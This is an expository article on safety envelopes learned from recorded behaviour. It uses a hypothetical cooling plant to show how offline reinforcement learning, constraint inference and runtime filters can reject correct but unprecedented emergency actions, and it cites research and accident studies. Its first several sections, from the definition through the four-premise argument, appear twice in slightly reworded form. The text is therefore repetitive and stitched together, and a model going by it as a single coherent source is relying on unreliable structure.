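# Safety envelopes learned from past behavior and the new but correct actions they reject

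## What a safety envelope learned from past behavior is

A safety envelope defines which actions a system may take in each situation it can meet. Whoever or whatever runs the system (an operator, a program, a trained model) has to stay within those limits. Engineers write some envelopes from their knowledge of the machinery. A learning algorithm derives others from records of what people did, setting the limits to fit that behavior. Those records do not show how an untried action would have turned out, so a learned envelope can exclude a good one. This hardly matters in routine operation, but it matters in a new kind of emergency, when the right response may be something nobody has had reason to try.

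### A cooling plant with 10,000 alarms

A hypothetical plant cools a hall full of machinery. Its log records 10,000 overheating alarms. Operators responded to 9,000 of them by reducing load (running the machines less hard so that they give off less heat) and to 1,000 by switching from the running pump to the spare. The plant also has valves that can flood the hall, but operators never used them because flooding ruins the machinery. One night both pumps fail, and a control fault prevents operators from reducing load. Flooding is now the right action because otherwise a fire will destroy the whole hall.

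This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A situation, or "state" in the technical literature, is everything the system can observe when it has to choose an action: the temperatures, the condition of each pump, whether the load controls respond. The actions are reducing load, switching pumps and flooding the hall. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of each action. Judging by the log, the operators' policy in an ordinary alarm was to reduce load with probability 0.9 and switch pumps with probability 0.1. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. We can assign −1 to either routine response for the lost work, −100 to a flooded hall and −10,000 to a burned hall. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions from someone worth imitating, so each logged alarm, with the operator's response, is a short demonstration.

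The support is the part of the record with enough examples to learn from. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the support of a situation s as the set of actions a for which Pr(a | s) > ε, where Pr(a | s) is the action's share of the recorded choices in s and ε is a small threshold. If ε is 0.01, the support of an ordinary alarm at the plant includes reducing load (0.9) and switching pumps (0.1) but not flooding (0). A situation that never occurs in the record has an empty support. An action is unprecedented if it is outside the support of the current situation.

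How this definition applies to the night of the double failure depends on how finely the plant's engineers chose to describe a situation. If the description includes the pumps and the load controls, the situation is new, so its support is empty and every action counts as unprecedented, including the useless ones. If the description is only "overheating alarm", the situation looks like the 10,000 before it. Reducing load and switching pumps then pass, though neither can help, and flooding fails because its share is zero. Flooding is therefore outside the support under both descriptions.

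When an envelope blocks an action, what the system does instead is called the fallback. For robots, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists handing over to a human and autonomous recovery among the interventions available during a task. Suppose the plant's fallback is to reduce load, the most common response in the log. In an ordinary alarm, this is a sensible default with a loss of 1. On the night of the double failure, it has no effect and the hall burns. Blocking an action that would have been correct is a false rejection, and passing one that does harm is a false acceptance. The harm from a false rejection depends heavily on the fallback.

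### Written limits and learned limits

Some envelopes are not based on records of behavior. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a rule that self-driving cars must stay far enough behind the car in front to stop without hitting it, even if it brakes as hard as is physically possible. If every car follows a set of such rules, they provably never collide. The proof requires that the designers fully know how the system behaves. Manheim contrasts this approach with cruder written limits, such as the circuit breakers that cap price movements on financial markets, which use no model of the market and guarantee much less. Because the distance rule restricts an action's consequences, it allows a maneuver that no driver has ever made, provided that the maneuver leaves enough room.

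An engineer at the cooling plant could write a rule of this sort, such as "keep the hall below some temperature", and flooding would satisfy it. The engineer could also write "never open the flood valves", which would block the right action just as an envelope learned from the log would. Written envelopes can therefore be wrong about new cases too, but somebody can ask the engineer what the rule was for.

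Engineers learn safety limits from behavior mainly because people find the limits hard to write down. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather at speed. Drivers judge the gap without being able to state the function. Often nobody thinks to state the limit at all. A person who asks a friend to clean the dishes doesn't add that the plates shouldn't be broken, and Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that the owner of a household robot would forget to say so just as easily. In other cases, engineers lack a usable model of the machine. Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues (2014), in *Safety Envelope for Security*, wanted to detect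 forged sensor readings on a robot but had no such model, so they learned an envelope from the robot's normal runs.

Records are plentiful, at least by count. In a commercial data center in China, similar to the invented plant, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on the cooling logs of two server rooms, as described in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The logs held about 180,000 samples over 20 months for one room and 140,000 over 15 months for the other, each with more than 100 measurements and settings. The controller set the fan speeds and valve openings of up to 11 cooling units. Its training combined written and learned limits. Engineers set temperature thresholds by hand, and the reward fell when readings rose past them, while the training objective also penalized straying from the recorded actions. The controller cut the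 cooling units' energy use by 14 to 21 percent relative to the old controls and broke no safety limit in over 2,000 hours. Yet Zhan and colleagues describe the coverage of their logs as quite narrow, because the existing controllers that produced them did much the same thing every day. Another year of such logs would add about a hundred thousand samples but might not include any new kind of response.

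A record of past behavior can be used to limit a system's actions in three ways. Constraint inference works out from demonstrations which actions or states the demonstrators were avoiding, and forbids those. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy for high reward from a fixed record, without trying anything out. Training can penalize actions that are rare or absent in the record, so the finished policy seldom or never picks them. A runtime filter checks each proposed action just before the system carries it out, and blocks or alters any that departs too far from demonstrated behavior.

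It may not be obvious why any of these should come out hostile to new actions, since a log of good behavior contains no examples of bad behavior to exclude. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, make the reason unusually plain. They look for a function that assigns to each traffic situation a set of controls (steering, braking and so on), learned from data on safe driving, and they first require that every recorded control fall inside the set for its situation. The set of all physically possible controls meets that requirement trivially. They therefore add a second one: the set must fit around the recorded points as tightly as possible. The data supply the points, and the demand for tightness, which comes from the designers, supplies the boundary. (Leung and colleagues use the learned sets to predict what other drivers might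 do, so in their case a tight fit makes the resulting safety standard less cautious than the usual ones, which allow for wilder behavior by others.)

Designers differ in how tightly they fit an envelope to past behavior, and Tiwari and colleagues deliberately made theirs loose. Their algorithm keeps only those relations between sensor readings that barely varied in normal runs, such as the one between a vehicle's change in speed and its acceleration. It discards limits on quantities that just happened to stay within some range. The envelope can therefore accept an acceleration that never occurred in the data, as long as the speed readings agree with it. Even so, they warn that an envelope learned on a road will probably raise many false alarms once the robot drives on sand or carries a heavy load.

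### The argument in four premises

The argument against learned envelopes has four premises, though the third is strictly a conclusion from the first two.

1. A learned envelope treats what lies outside the record as unsafe.
2. In some new emergencies the correct action lies outside the record.
3. So the envelope rejects the correct action in those emergencies.
4. These rejections cost more than the envelope saves by stopping bad new actions.

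Premise 1 describes a tendency that researchers in the field acknowledge. Kim, Swamy and colleagues complain that constraint learning typically ends up forbidding everything the expert did not do, when the aim was to forbid only what is unsafe. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticize a strict existing formulation in which a learned function φ gives every situation-action pair a probability of being safe, where "safe" means falling within the distribution of the demonstrations. The estimated chance that a whole course of action breaks the constraints is one minus the product of these probabilities. Suppose a plan for the cooling plant is to sound the evacuation alarm (φ = 0.95), cut the power (0.95) and flood the hall (0.01). The product is about 0.009, so the estimated chance of a violation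 is 99 percent, mainly because one step is unfamiliar. Papadopoulos and Vouros treat pairs outside the demonstrations as only probably unsafe and try to leave room for them, so premise 1 is a matter of degree, as an envelope can either forbid unfamiliar actions outright or only disfavor them.

Premise 2 is true of the plant because the example was built that way. We need evidence from real emergencies to know whether it is true elsewhere. Coping with failed pumps is part of what the plant's protection is for, so the premise can't be answered by saying that the double pump failure lies beyond the conditions for which anyone promised safety. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that safety claims hold only within a defined operating domain, but it also distinguishes that domain from the data. For a car built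 for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain, whereas a rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside it and is something the model may have failed to learn. The double pump failure is like the rare sign, because it lies inside the domain although the log contains no night like this one.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2 on two conditions. First, "treats as unsafe" has to mean "blocks", because an envelope that only discourages new actions may still allow a sufficiently promising one. Second, "outside the record" has to mean the same thing in both premises. In premise 2 it naturally means "nobody ever did this", but a loose envelope like that of Tiwari and colleagues extends well past what anybody did. If nobody has ever taken the correct action but the envelope still includes it, both premises can sound true while premise 3 is false.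 Much of the disagreement about learned envelopes is probably about how far a given method generalizes beyond its data.

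## What a safety envelope learned from past behavior is

A safety envelope is the set of actions a system is allowed to take in each situation it can meet. Whoever or whatever runs the system (an operator, a program, a trained model) must stay within that set. Engineers write some envelopes from their knowledge of the machinery. Learning algorithms derive others from records of what people did, drawing the limit around that behavior. Those records do not show how an untried action would have turned out, so the limit can exclude a good one. This hardly matters in routine operation, but it matters in a new kind of emergency, when the right response may be something nobody has had reason to try.

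### A cooling plant with 10,000 alarms

Suppose a plant cools a hall full of machinery, and its log holds 10,000 overheating alarms. Operators answered 9,000 of them by reducing load (running the machines less hard so that they give off less heat) and 1,000 by switching to the spare pump. They never opened the valves that flood the hall, because flooding ruins the machinery. Then both pumps fail, and a control fault prevents the operators from reducing load. Flooding the hall is now the right action, because otherwise a fire will destroy the whole hall.

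This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A situation (called a "state" in the technical literature) is everything the system can observe when it has to choose an action. Here, that means the temperatures, the condition of each pump, and whether the load controls respond. The actions are reducing load, switching pumps and flooding the hall. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Judging by the log, the operators' policy in an ordinary alarm was to reduce load with probability 0.9 and switch pumps with probability 0.1. A reward is a number that scores an outcome. Suppose either routine response scores −1 for the lost work, a flooded hall −100 and a burned hall −10,000. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions from someone worth imitating, so each logged alarm and the operator's response form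 a short demonstration.

The support is the part of the record with enough examples to learn from. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the support of a situation s as the set of actions a for which Pr(a | s) > ε, where Pr(a | s) is the action's share of the recorded choices in s and ε is a small threshold. If ε is 0.01, the support of an ordinary alarm at the plant includes reducing load (0.9) and switching pumps (0.1) but not flooding (0). A situation that never occurs in the record has an empty support. An action is unprecedented if it is outside the support of the current situation.

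On the night of the double failure, flooding is outside the support however the plant's engineers chose to describe a situation, but whether the other actions are too depends on how detailed the description is. If it includes the pumps and the load controls, the situation is new, its support is empty, and every action counts as unprecedented, including the useless ones. If it is only "overheating alarm", the situation looks like the 10,000 before it, so reducing load and switching pumps pass, though neither can achieve anything, and flooding fails because its share is zero.

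The fallback is what the system does when the envelope blocks an action. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) includes handing over to a human and autonomous recovery among the possible interventions during a robot's task. Suppose the plant's fallback is to reduce load, the most common response in the log. In an ordinary alarm, that is a sensible default and results in a loss of 1. On the night of the double failure, reducing load has no effect and the hall burns. Blocking an action that would have been correct is a false rejection, and passing one that does harm is a false acceptance. How bad a false rejection is depends heavily on the fallback.

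### Written limits and learned limits

Some envelopes are not based on records of behavior. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) gives the example of a rule that a self-driving car must stay far enough behind the car in front to stop without hitting it, even if that car brakes as hard as is physically possible. If every car follows a set of such rules, they can be proved never to collide. The proof requires the designers to fully know how the system behaves. Manheim contrasts it with cruder written limits, such as the circuit breakers that cap price movements on financial markets, which use no model of the market and guarantee much less. The distance rule is based on consequences, so it allows a maneuver that no driver has ever made, provided that the maneuver leaves enough room.

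An engineer at the cooling plant could write a rule of this sort, such as one requiring the hall to stay below some temperature, and flooding would satisfy it. The engineer could also write "never open the flood valves", which would block the right move just as an envelope learned from the log would. Written envelopes can also be wrong about new cases, but someone can ask the engineer what the rule was for.

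Engineers learn safety limits from behavior mainly because people find the limits hard to write down. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather at speed. Drivers judge the gap without being able to state the function. Often nobody thinks to state the limit. A person who asks a friend to clean the dishes does not add that the plates shouldn't be broken, and Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, point out that the owner of a household robot could easily forget to say so. In other cases the engineers lack a usable model of the machine. Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues (2014), in *Safety Envelope for Security*, had no such model of their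 robot, so they learned an envelope from its normal runs to detect forged sensor readings.

Records are plentiful, at least by count. The invented plant closely resembles a real commercial data center in China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained on the cooling logs of two of its server rooms. One room's logs held about 180,000 samples over 20 months and the other's about 140,000 over 15 months, with more than 100 measurements and settings in each sample. The actions were the fan speeds and valve openings of up to 11 cooling units. Engineers set the temperature thresholds by hand, and the reward fell when readings rose past them. The training objective also penalized the controller for straying from the recorded actions, so it had both written and learned limits. The controller made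 the cooling 14 to 21 percent more energy-efficient than the old controls did, and broke no safety limit in over 2,000 hours. Yet Zhan and colleagues describe the coverage of their logs as quite narrow, because the existing controllers had produced them. Another year of such logs would add about 100,000 samples but might not show any new kind of response.

A record of past behavior can limit a system's actions in three ways. In constraint inference, an algorithm infers from demonstrations which actions or states the demonstrators were avoiding, and forbids them. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy for high reward from a fixed record, without trying anything out. The training can penalize actions that rarely or never appear in the record, so that the policy seldom or never picks them. A runtime filter checks each proposed action just before the system carries it out, and blocks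 or alters those that depart too far from demonstrated behavior.

It may not be obvious why any of these should come out hostile to new actions, since a log of good behavior contains no examples of bad behavior to exclude. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, make the reason unusually plain. They look for a function that assigns to each traffic situation a set of controls (steering, braking and so on), learned from data on safe driving, and they require that every recorded control fall inside the set for its situation. The set of all physically possible controls meets that requirement trivially. They therefore also require the set to fit around the recorded points as tightly as possible. The data supply the points, and the demand for tightness, which comes from the designers, supplies the boundary. (Leung and colleagues use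 the learned sets to predict what other drivers might do, so in their case a tight fit makes the resulting safety standard less cautious than the usual ones, which allow for wilder behavior by others.)

Designers choose different degrees of tightness for their envelopes. Tiwari and colleagues deliberately made theirs loose. Their algorithm keeps only relations between sensor readings that barely varied in normal runs, such as the one between a vehicle's change in speed and its acceleration, and discards limits on quantities that merely happened to stay within some range. The envelope can therefore accept an acceleration that never occurred in the data if the speed readings agree with it. Even so, they warn that an envelope learned on a road will probably raise many false alarms once the robot drives on sand or carries a heavy load.

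### The argument in four premises

The case against learned envelopes has four premises, though the third is strictly a conclusion from the two before it.

1. A learned envelope treats what lies outside the record as unsafe.
2. In some new emergencies the correct action lies outside the record.
3. So the envelope rejects the correct action in those emergencies.
4. These rejections cost more than the envelope saves by stopping bad new actions.

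Researchers in the field acknowledge the tendency that premise 1 describes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) criticizes an existing formulation that shows how strict the result can be. In that formulation, a learned function φ gives every situation-action pair a probability of being safe, where "safe" means only that the pair falls within the distribution of the demonstrations. A course of action's score for breaking the constraints is one minus the product of these probabilities. Suppose a plan for the cooling plant has three steps: sounding the evacuation alarm (φ = 0.95), cutting the power (0.95) and flooding the hall (0.01). The product is about 0.009, so the plan scores about 0.99 out of 1 for violation, almost entirely because of one unfamiliar step. Papadopoulos and Vouros treat pairs outside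 the demonstrations as only probably unsafe and try to leave room for them, so premise 1 is a matter of degree, and an envelope can either forbid unfamiliar actions or only discourage them.

Premise 2 is true of the plant by construction, and only real emergencies can show whether it is true elsewhere. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that safety claims hold only within a defined operating domain, and it separates that domain from the data. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain, whereas a rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside it, though the model may have failed to learn it. The double pump failure is like the rare sign, because coping with failed pumps is part of what the plant's protection is for, and the log just happens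 to contain no night like this one. The failure is therefore not beyond the conditions for which anyone promised safety, as a skeptic might claim.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2 on two conditions. First, "treats as unsafe" has to mean "blocks", because an envelope that only discourages new actions may still allow a sufficiently promising one. Second, "outside the record" has to mean the same thing in both premises. In premise 2 it naturally reads as "nobody ever did this", but a loose envelope like the one on the robot extends well past anything in its data. If the correct action has never been taken but still falls inside the envelope, both premises can sound true while premise 3 is false.

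People who make this argument say that learned envelopes systematically reject good new actions, meaning that the rejection does not depend on the action's merit. Flooding the hall on the night of the double failure would save it, while flooding it on an ordinary afternoon because of a broken thermometer would wreck it for nothing. An envelope that satisfies premise 1 blocks both because operators have never flooded the hall. The envelope would have this defect even if the plant ran for thirty years without a single false rejection. A second envelope learned in the same way from the same log would make the same mistake, so it could not catch the error the way a second instrument can catch random noise.

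Research on neural network monitors, which discard a network's unreliable outputs, makes the same distinction. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it discards incorrect predictions, and that detecting inputs unlike the training data is a poor substitute. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, under which a good monitor accepts a correct prediction even on an unfamiliar input. By that standard, novelty does not in itself make an action wrong, though it can be useful evidence that the action is wrong. The defense of learned envelopes is that operators usually had reasons for what they avoided, so unprecedented actions as a group may be much worse than familiar ones.

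This is why premise 4, a claim about losses, does not follow from premise 3. With the rewards given above, blocking a correct flooding raises the loss from 100 to 10,000, an increase of 9,900. Blocking a mistaken flooding in an ordinary alarm, with reducing load as the fallback, lowers the loss from 100 to 1, a reduction of 99. One false rejection therefore cancels the benefit of 100 correct ones. If faulty sensors or a badly trained controller propose more than 100 mistaken floodings for every correct one, the plant is better off with the envelope, even though the hall will burn down when the envelope blocks a correct flooding.

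Opinion is divided on whether allowing actions outside the record does more good than harm. Ni and colleagues argue that such actions are not inherently undesirable and that excessive caution forgoes benefits, but they have in mind systems that keep learning after deployment and can correct a bad guess. A controller that floods a hall by mistake gets no second try. In support of caution, the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* cites the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine learning systems tend to fail when they encounter something new. If he is right, a learned controller's proposals are least trustworthy in the situations where the record offers the least evidence against them, and there could be many mistaken floodings for each correct one.

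## What makes a response new, and what makes it correct

Weighing correct floodings against mistaken ones requires judging separately whether each flooding is new and whether it is right. Creativity researchers define the two separately. In *What Does Creativity Mean in Safety-Critical Environments?*, Bourgeois-Bougrine (2020) counts a response as creative only if it is original and also fits the constraints of the task. A learned envelope checks only for originality, and what it treats as original depends on how its designers chose to record past behavior.

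### Four kinds of novelty

A response can be new because of the situation, the action, the combination or order of actions, or the kind of action. The table gives a cooling plant example of each, assuming a strict envelope that blocks everything outside the support.

| What is new | Example | When the envelope blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Operators reduce load in the first alarm ever to coincide with a burst pipe | Only if the record describes the state of the pipes |
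| The action | Operators flood the hall in an ordinary alarm | Always |
| The combination or order | Operators reduce load and also switch pumps, though every alarm in the log shows one or the other | Only if the record stores whole responses |
| The kind of action | Operators connect a fire engine's hose to the cooling circuit | Always, if anything proposes it |

A familiar action can be a mistake in a new situation. Switching to the spare pump is as routine as reducing load, but if a pipe has burst, it keeps water pouring onto the floor.

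Flooding and the fire engine would need different remedies. The plant's control system has a command for the flood valves, so a controller can propose flooding and a looser envelope could let it through. The system has no command for attaching a fire engine's hose, so no controller will propose that, however loose the envelope, and it will happen only if a person thinks of it.

Emergencies probably produce many responses that combine familiar elements in new ways. Bourgeois-Bougrine discusses *bricolage*, a new combination of resources already at hand, and notes that time pressure makes it more likely because people have no chance to look for anything else. Whether an envelope blocks such a response depends on what it records as a unit, such as a single action or a whole combination.

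### How the record's units decide what is new

Suppose the plant has ten familiar valve movements and an emergency calls for three of them in order. With repetition allowed, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences, of which the log contains 40. The number of sequences inside the support depends on what the record stores, even when the operators' behavior is the same. If it stores single movements, all 1,000 sequences are inside, because every movement in them is familiar. If it stores whole sequences, 960 are outside. If it stores adjacent pairs, and operators have at some time followed each movement with three different ones, there are 30 recorded pairs. A sequence then has ten options for its first movement and three for each later one, so 90 sequences are inside, including 50 that no operator has ever carried out.

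The same choice of units arises in process mining, which reconstructs how an organization works from its event logs. Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, count single activities, pairs in which one activity directly follows another, or whole sequences. They then estimate how much is missing from a log with a formula that ecologists use for undiscovered species. For a log with S kinds of item, of which f₁ appear once and f₂ appear twice, the estimated total is S + f₁²/(2f₂). Their example is a log of nine events: A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. It contains five activities, two of them seen once and two seen twice, so the estimate is 5 + 4/4 = 6 and the log looks 83 percent complete. The same nine events contain seven different adjacent pairs, six seen once and one seen twice, so the estimate is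 7 + 36/2 = 25 and the log looks 28 percent complete. Nine events are too few for a reliable estimate of either total, but longer units typically make a log look less complete.

The formula assumes that each kind of item has a fixed probability of appearing. The plant's log contains only two responses, both common, so by this measure it is complete. It may well be complete for what operators do in ordinary alarms, but that doesn't show what they should do when both pumps fail. Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024), in *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery*, argue that whether a log is representative depends on the question it is used to answer.

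Storing small units lets more new responses through, but it also lets through bad combinations of familiar actions. Operators at the plant often start a pump with its outlet valve open, and often close the valve with the pump off. A record of single movements would therefore allow them to start the pump with the valve closed, which could burst a pipe.

*Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) studies this trade-off in medicine, where an action is often a combination of drugs. Three treatments, each given or withheld, make eight combinations. The standard method estimates the value of each combination separately and learns little about the rare ones. Tang and colleagues instead estimate the value of a combination a in situation s as a sum, Q(s, a) = q₁(s, a₁) + q₂(s, a₂) + q₃(s, a₃), where each term depends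 on only one treatment. This takes six estimates per situation instead of eight. With ten options in each of three places, as in the valve sequences, it would take 30 instead of 1,000. Their method did better than the standard one when data were scarce, and on real clinical records it better captured the effects of uncommon combinations.

The sum leaves out any interaction between the parts. In a simple test case with two choices, Tang and colleagues found that it still identified the best option when the two effects reinforced each other, but could go wrong when they interfered strongly. *BraVE* (2024), which proposes a rival method, argues that the parts of an action are often not independent in real-world settings. Tang and colleagues want people to use domain knowledge to decide where the sum is safe to use, so the decision about the pump and the valve would need someone who knows about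 the pipe.

For continuous quantities such as flow or temperature, the choice of scale affects which values count as unusual. Many methods for detecting unusual data flag points where the probability density is low, meaning that data are sparse there. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the result depends on the scale even if the model of the data is perfect. Changing from a quantity x to z = f(x) divides the density by the absolute value of the derivative f′(x). Suppose a plant's operators have set the coolant flow v anywhere between 0 and 1 (the maximum), with density 2v, so that low flows are rare. A filter that blocks settings with a density below 0.5 then blocks every flow under a quarter of the maximum. Now suppose the log stores the pressure drop along the pipe instead, which is roughly proportional to v². The derivative of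 v² is 2v, so the density becomes 2v/2v = 1 everywhere, and the same filter blocks nothing. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of scale can even reverse the ranking of common and rare points. Collecting more data does not settle which scale is right, so designers need some other knowledge of what makes a setting unusual.

Premise 2 of the argument against learned envelopes is that the correct action sometimes lies outside the record. This premise is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whether an "action" is a single movement or a whole sequence. A response can be a new sequence of valve movements that individually appear thousands of times in the record.

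### Correct in advance and correct by result

An action is correct in advance if no available alternative had a lower expected loss, given the evidence that the people involved had or could have obtained in time. It is correct by result if it turned out at least as well as the alternatives would have. The two standards often agree, but because of luck an action can meet one and fail the other.

Suppose both pumps have failed and the control panel indicates that the load controls have failed too. The operators cannot tell whether the controls have really failed or the panel is wrong, and they reasonably put the chance of a real fault at one in five. Flooding the hall loses 100 either way. Trying to reduce load loses 10,000 if the fault is real and 1 if it is not, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 2,001. Flooding is therefore correct in advance, and it would still be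 correct if the chance of a real fault were as low as 1 percent.

If the fault was only in the panel, an operator who flooded the hall made a good decision but was unlucky and lost 100, while one who tried to reduce load made a bad decision but was lucky and lost only 1. Judged by results, the second operator did better, and this will happen on four nights out of five. If an algorithm learned from the results of five such nights, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them would include a fire, and it would then learn that flooding is a mistake.

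A count of false rejections should use the first standard. An envelope that blocks flooding on such a night has blocked the correct action, even if the panel was faulty and the hall survives. Otherwise a lucky outcome would count in the envelope's favor, even though the envelope would block flooding again on the same evidence and risk losing the hall.

The distinction is hard to apply to collections of accidents because people choose the accidents by outcome. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) analyzes 14 airline accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. In one, TACA flight 110, the pilots slowed a Boeing 737 with a sideslip, which airline pilots do not normally use in large aircraft. They could not be sure it would work. The safe landing alone does not show that the sideslip was the correct choice at the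 time. That depends on what else the pilots could have done and how likely each option was to fail. By design, the study also leaves out any crews who made equally sensible choices and died.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

People find correct responses in different ways, and a record of their behavior captures some of these better than others. Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels of performance. Skill-based performance is practiced movement that needs no conscious attention, such as riding a bicycle. In rule-based performance, a person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, often one that has worked before. In knowledge-based performance, earlier encounters supply no rule, so the person has to formulate a goal, think of possible plans and test them, either by trial and error or against a mental model of how the system works.

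An operator at the plant who turns a valve smoothly is using a skill, and one who reduces load whenever the overheating alarm sounds is following a rule. Flooding the hall for the first time takes knowledge, because the operator has to reason that the hall needs to lose heat, that water absorbs heat, and that the flood valves release water.

A long enough log can cover the first two levels. A learned envelope is much like Rasmussen's stored rules, since both link recognized situations to actions that have succeeded before. He argued that information used at the rule level can select or modify a rule but cannot generate a new one or predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. He illustrated this with testimony from operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One had taken a high gauge reading to mean too much water because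 he was interpreting it by an emergency procedure designed for other accidents. Another said the crew had still been trying to determine which procedure to follow, though nobody had written one for what was happening. Their testimony also shows how hard it can be to decide which action was correct given what could be known at the time, since that requires judging whether a competent crew could have recognized soon enough that the gauge was misleading.

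Sarter and colleagues add that pilots constantly adapt rules. They cite observations and interviews at American Airlines in which 42 percent of flights met weather, air traffic control or technical problems that required some adaptation of standard rules or procedures. Records of past flights would therefore include many departures from the manual. An envelope learned from pilots' behavior may thus have an advantage over one copied from the manual, because it would allow many sensible adaptations that the copied one would block.

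Knowledge-based responses are harder to cover, but it may be possible. In *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Paries and Somvang (2017) treat Rasmussen's levels as degrees of abstraction at which people recognize regularities. On this reading, even a new plan draws on the past. The plant's log has no record of flooding the hall, but it does include thousands of measurements of water carrying heat away. An algorithm that learned how water removes heat could predict that flooding would cool the hall. An envelope based on how often operators chose each action discards that information.

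### Which surprises a record could cover

Paries and Somvang collect many of the typologies of unexpected events that safety researchers have proposed. Some types are surprising only in their details. The organizational theorists Weick and Sutcliffe include events whose timing, duration or size differs from what people expected. Lanir calls a surprise situational if it fits people's existing model of the world. Paries speaks of "ignorance of when" for phenomena such as earthquakes, whose mechanism is at least partly understood but whose date is not. Except when the surprise is an event's size, records can cover the right response to all of these, because people can respond well to an earthquake without having predicted its date. An earthquake larger than any in the record may call for a different response.

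Paries's "ignorance of why" covers phenomena that people know but cannot explain, such as some diseases. Learned limits could be most useful here, because an envelope can permit a treatment that has worked repeatedly even if nobody knows why it works. However, nobody will be able to predict when it will stop working.

Westrum sorts threats by whether an organization can prepare for them. Regular threats, such as a medication error that affects a single patient (Hollnagel, 2008), occur often enough for organizations to develop a standard response. Irregular threats, such as the failure aboard Apollo 13, can each be imagined, but they are too numerous and varied for anyone to prepare a response to every one. The 960 missing valve sequences pose a similar difficulty. Pooling logs from many plants would fill some of the gaps, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the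 number of plants.

Westrum uses the term "unexampled event" for a situation that appears in no record, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lanir's fundamental surprises, which defeat people's model of the world, and Paries's "ignorance of what" describe much the same thing. The record may still contain the parts of a good response. When US authorities ordered every civilian aircraft to land that day, the order was unprecedented, but each landing was a familiar procedure. A safety envelope that checked individual landings would have allowed this response, but one that checked nationwide traffic patterns would have rejected it.

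Even when a good new response exists, people often fail to find it. Paries and Somvang cite a NASA review of voluntary reports by flight crews, which found that crews handled over 86 percent of emergencies well when a checklist existed but only about 7 percent when none did. Voluntary reports are not a random sample, and emergencies without a checklist may be harder. Still, if the gap is even roughly right, most of the actions an envelope would block in such emergencies are wrong, because the crew has not thought of the right one.

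## What the absence of an action from the record can show

An action may be missing from a record for any of four reasons. At the cooling plant, a rule may have forbidden flooding. Flooding may never have been useful, because reducing load or switching pumps always solved the problem at a hundredth of the cost. It may have been impossible, for example because the valves had rusted shut. Or it may never have occurred to anyone, since people who seldom think of a good new response in an emergency leave few examples of one in their logs.

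Each of these histories produces the same log, with no flooding in 10,000 alarms, but they differ in what they imply for the night when both pumps fail. If a rule prohibited flooding, someone may have known of a danger. Rusted valves matter only if nobody has repaired them since. If flooding was never useful before, or nobody thought of it, its absence from the log is no reason to avoid it now.

### Counting the occasions

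How strongly a missing action points to a rule depends on how often people had reason to take it. Suppose that an engineer who has not yet read the log puts the probability that a rule forbids flooding at 0.2, and trusts operators to obey any such rule. Flooding is drastic, so the engineer assumes that operators who were free to flood would do so only 5 percent of the time when it would have helped. If there were n such occasions and the log shows no flooding, Bayes' theorem gives

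Pr(forbidden | no flooding) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ)

where 0.95ⁿ is the probability that free operators would have passed up all n chances. After 100 occasions that probability is about 0.006, and the engineer should be about 98 percent sure of a rule. After 27 occasions the odds are about even. After none, 0.95⁰ is 1 and the answer is still 0.2.

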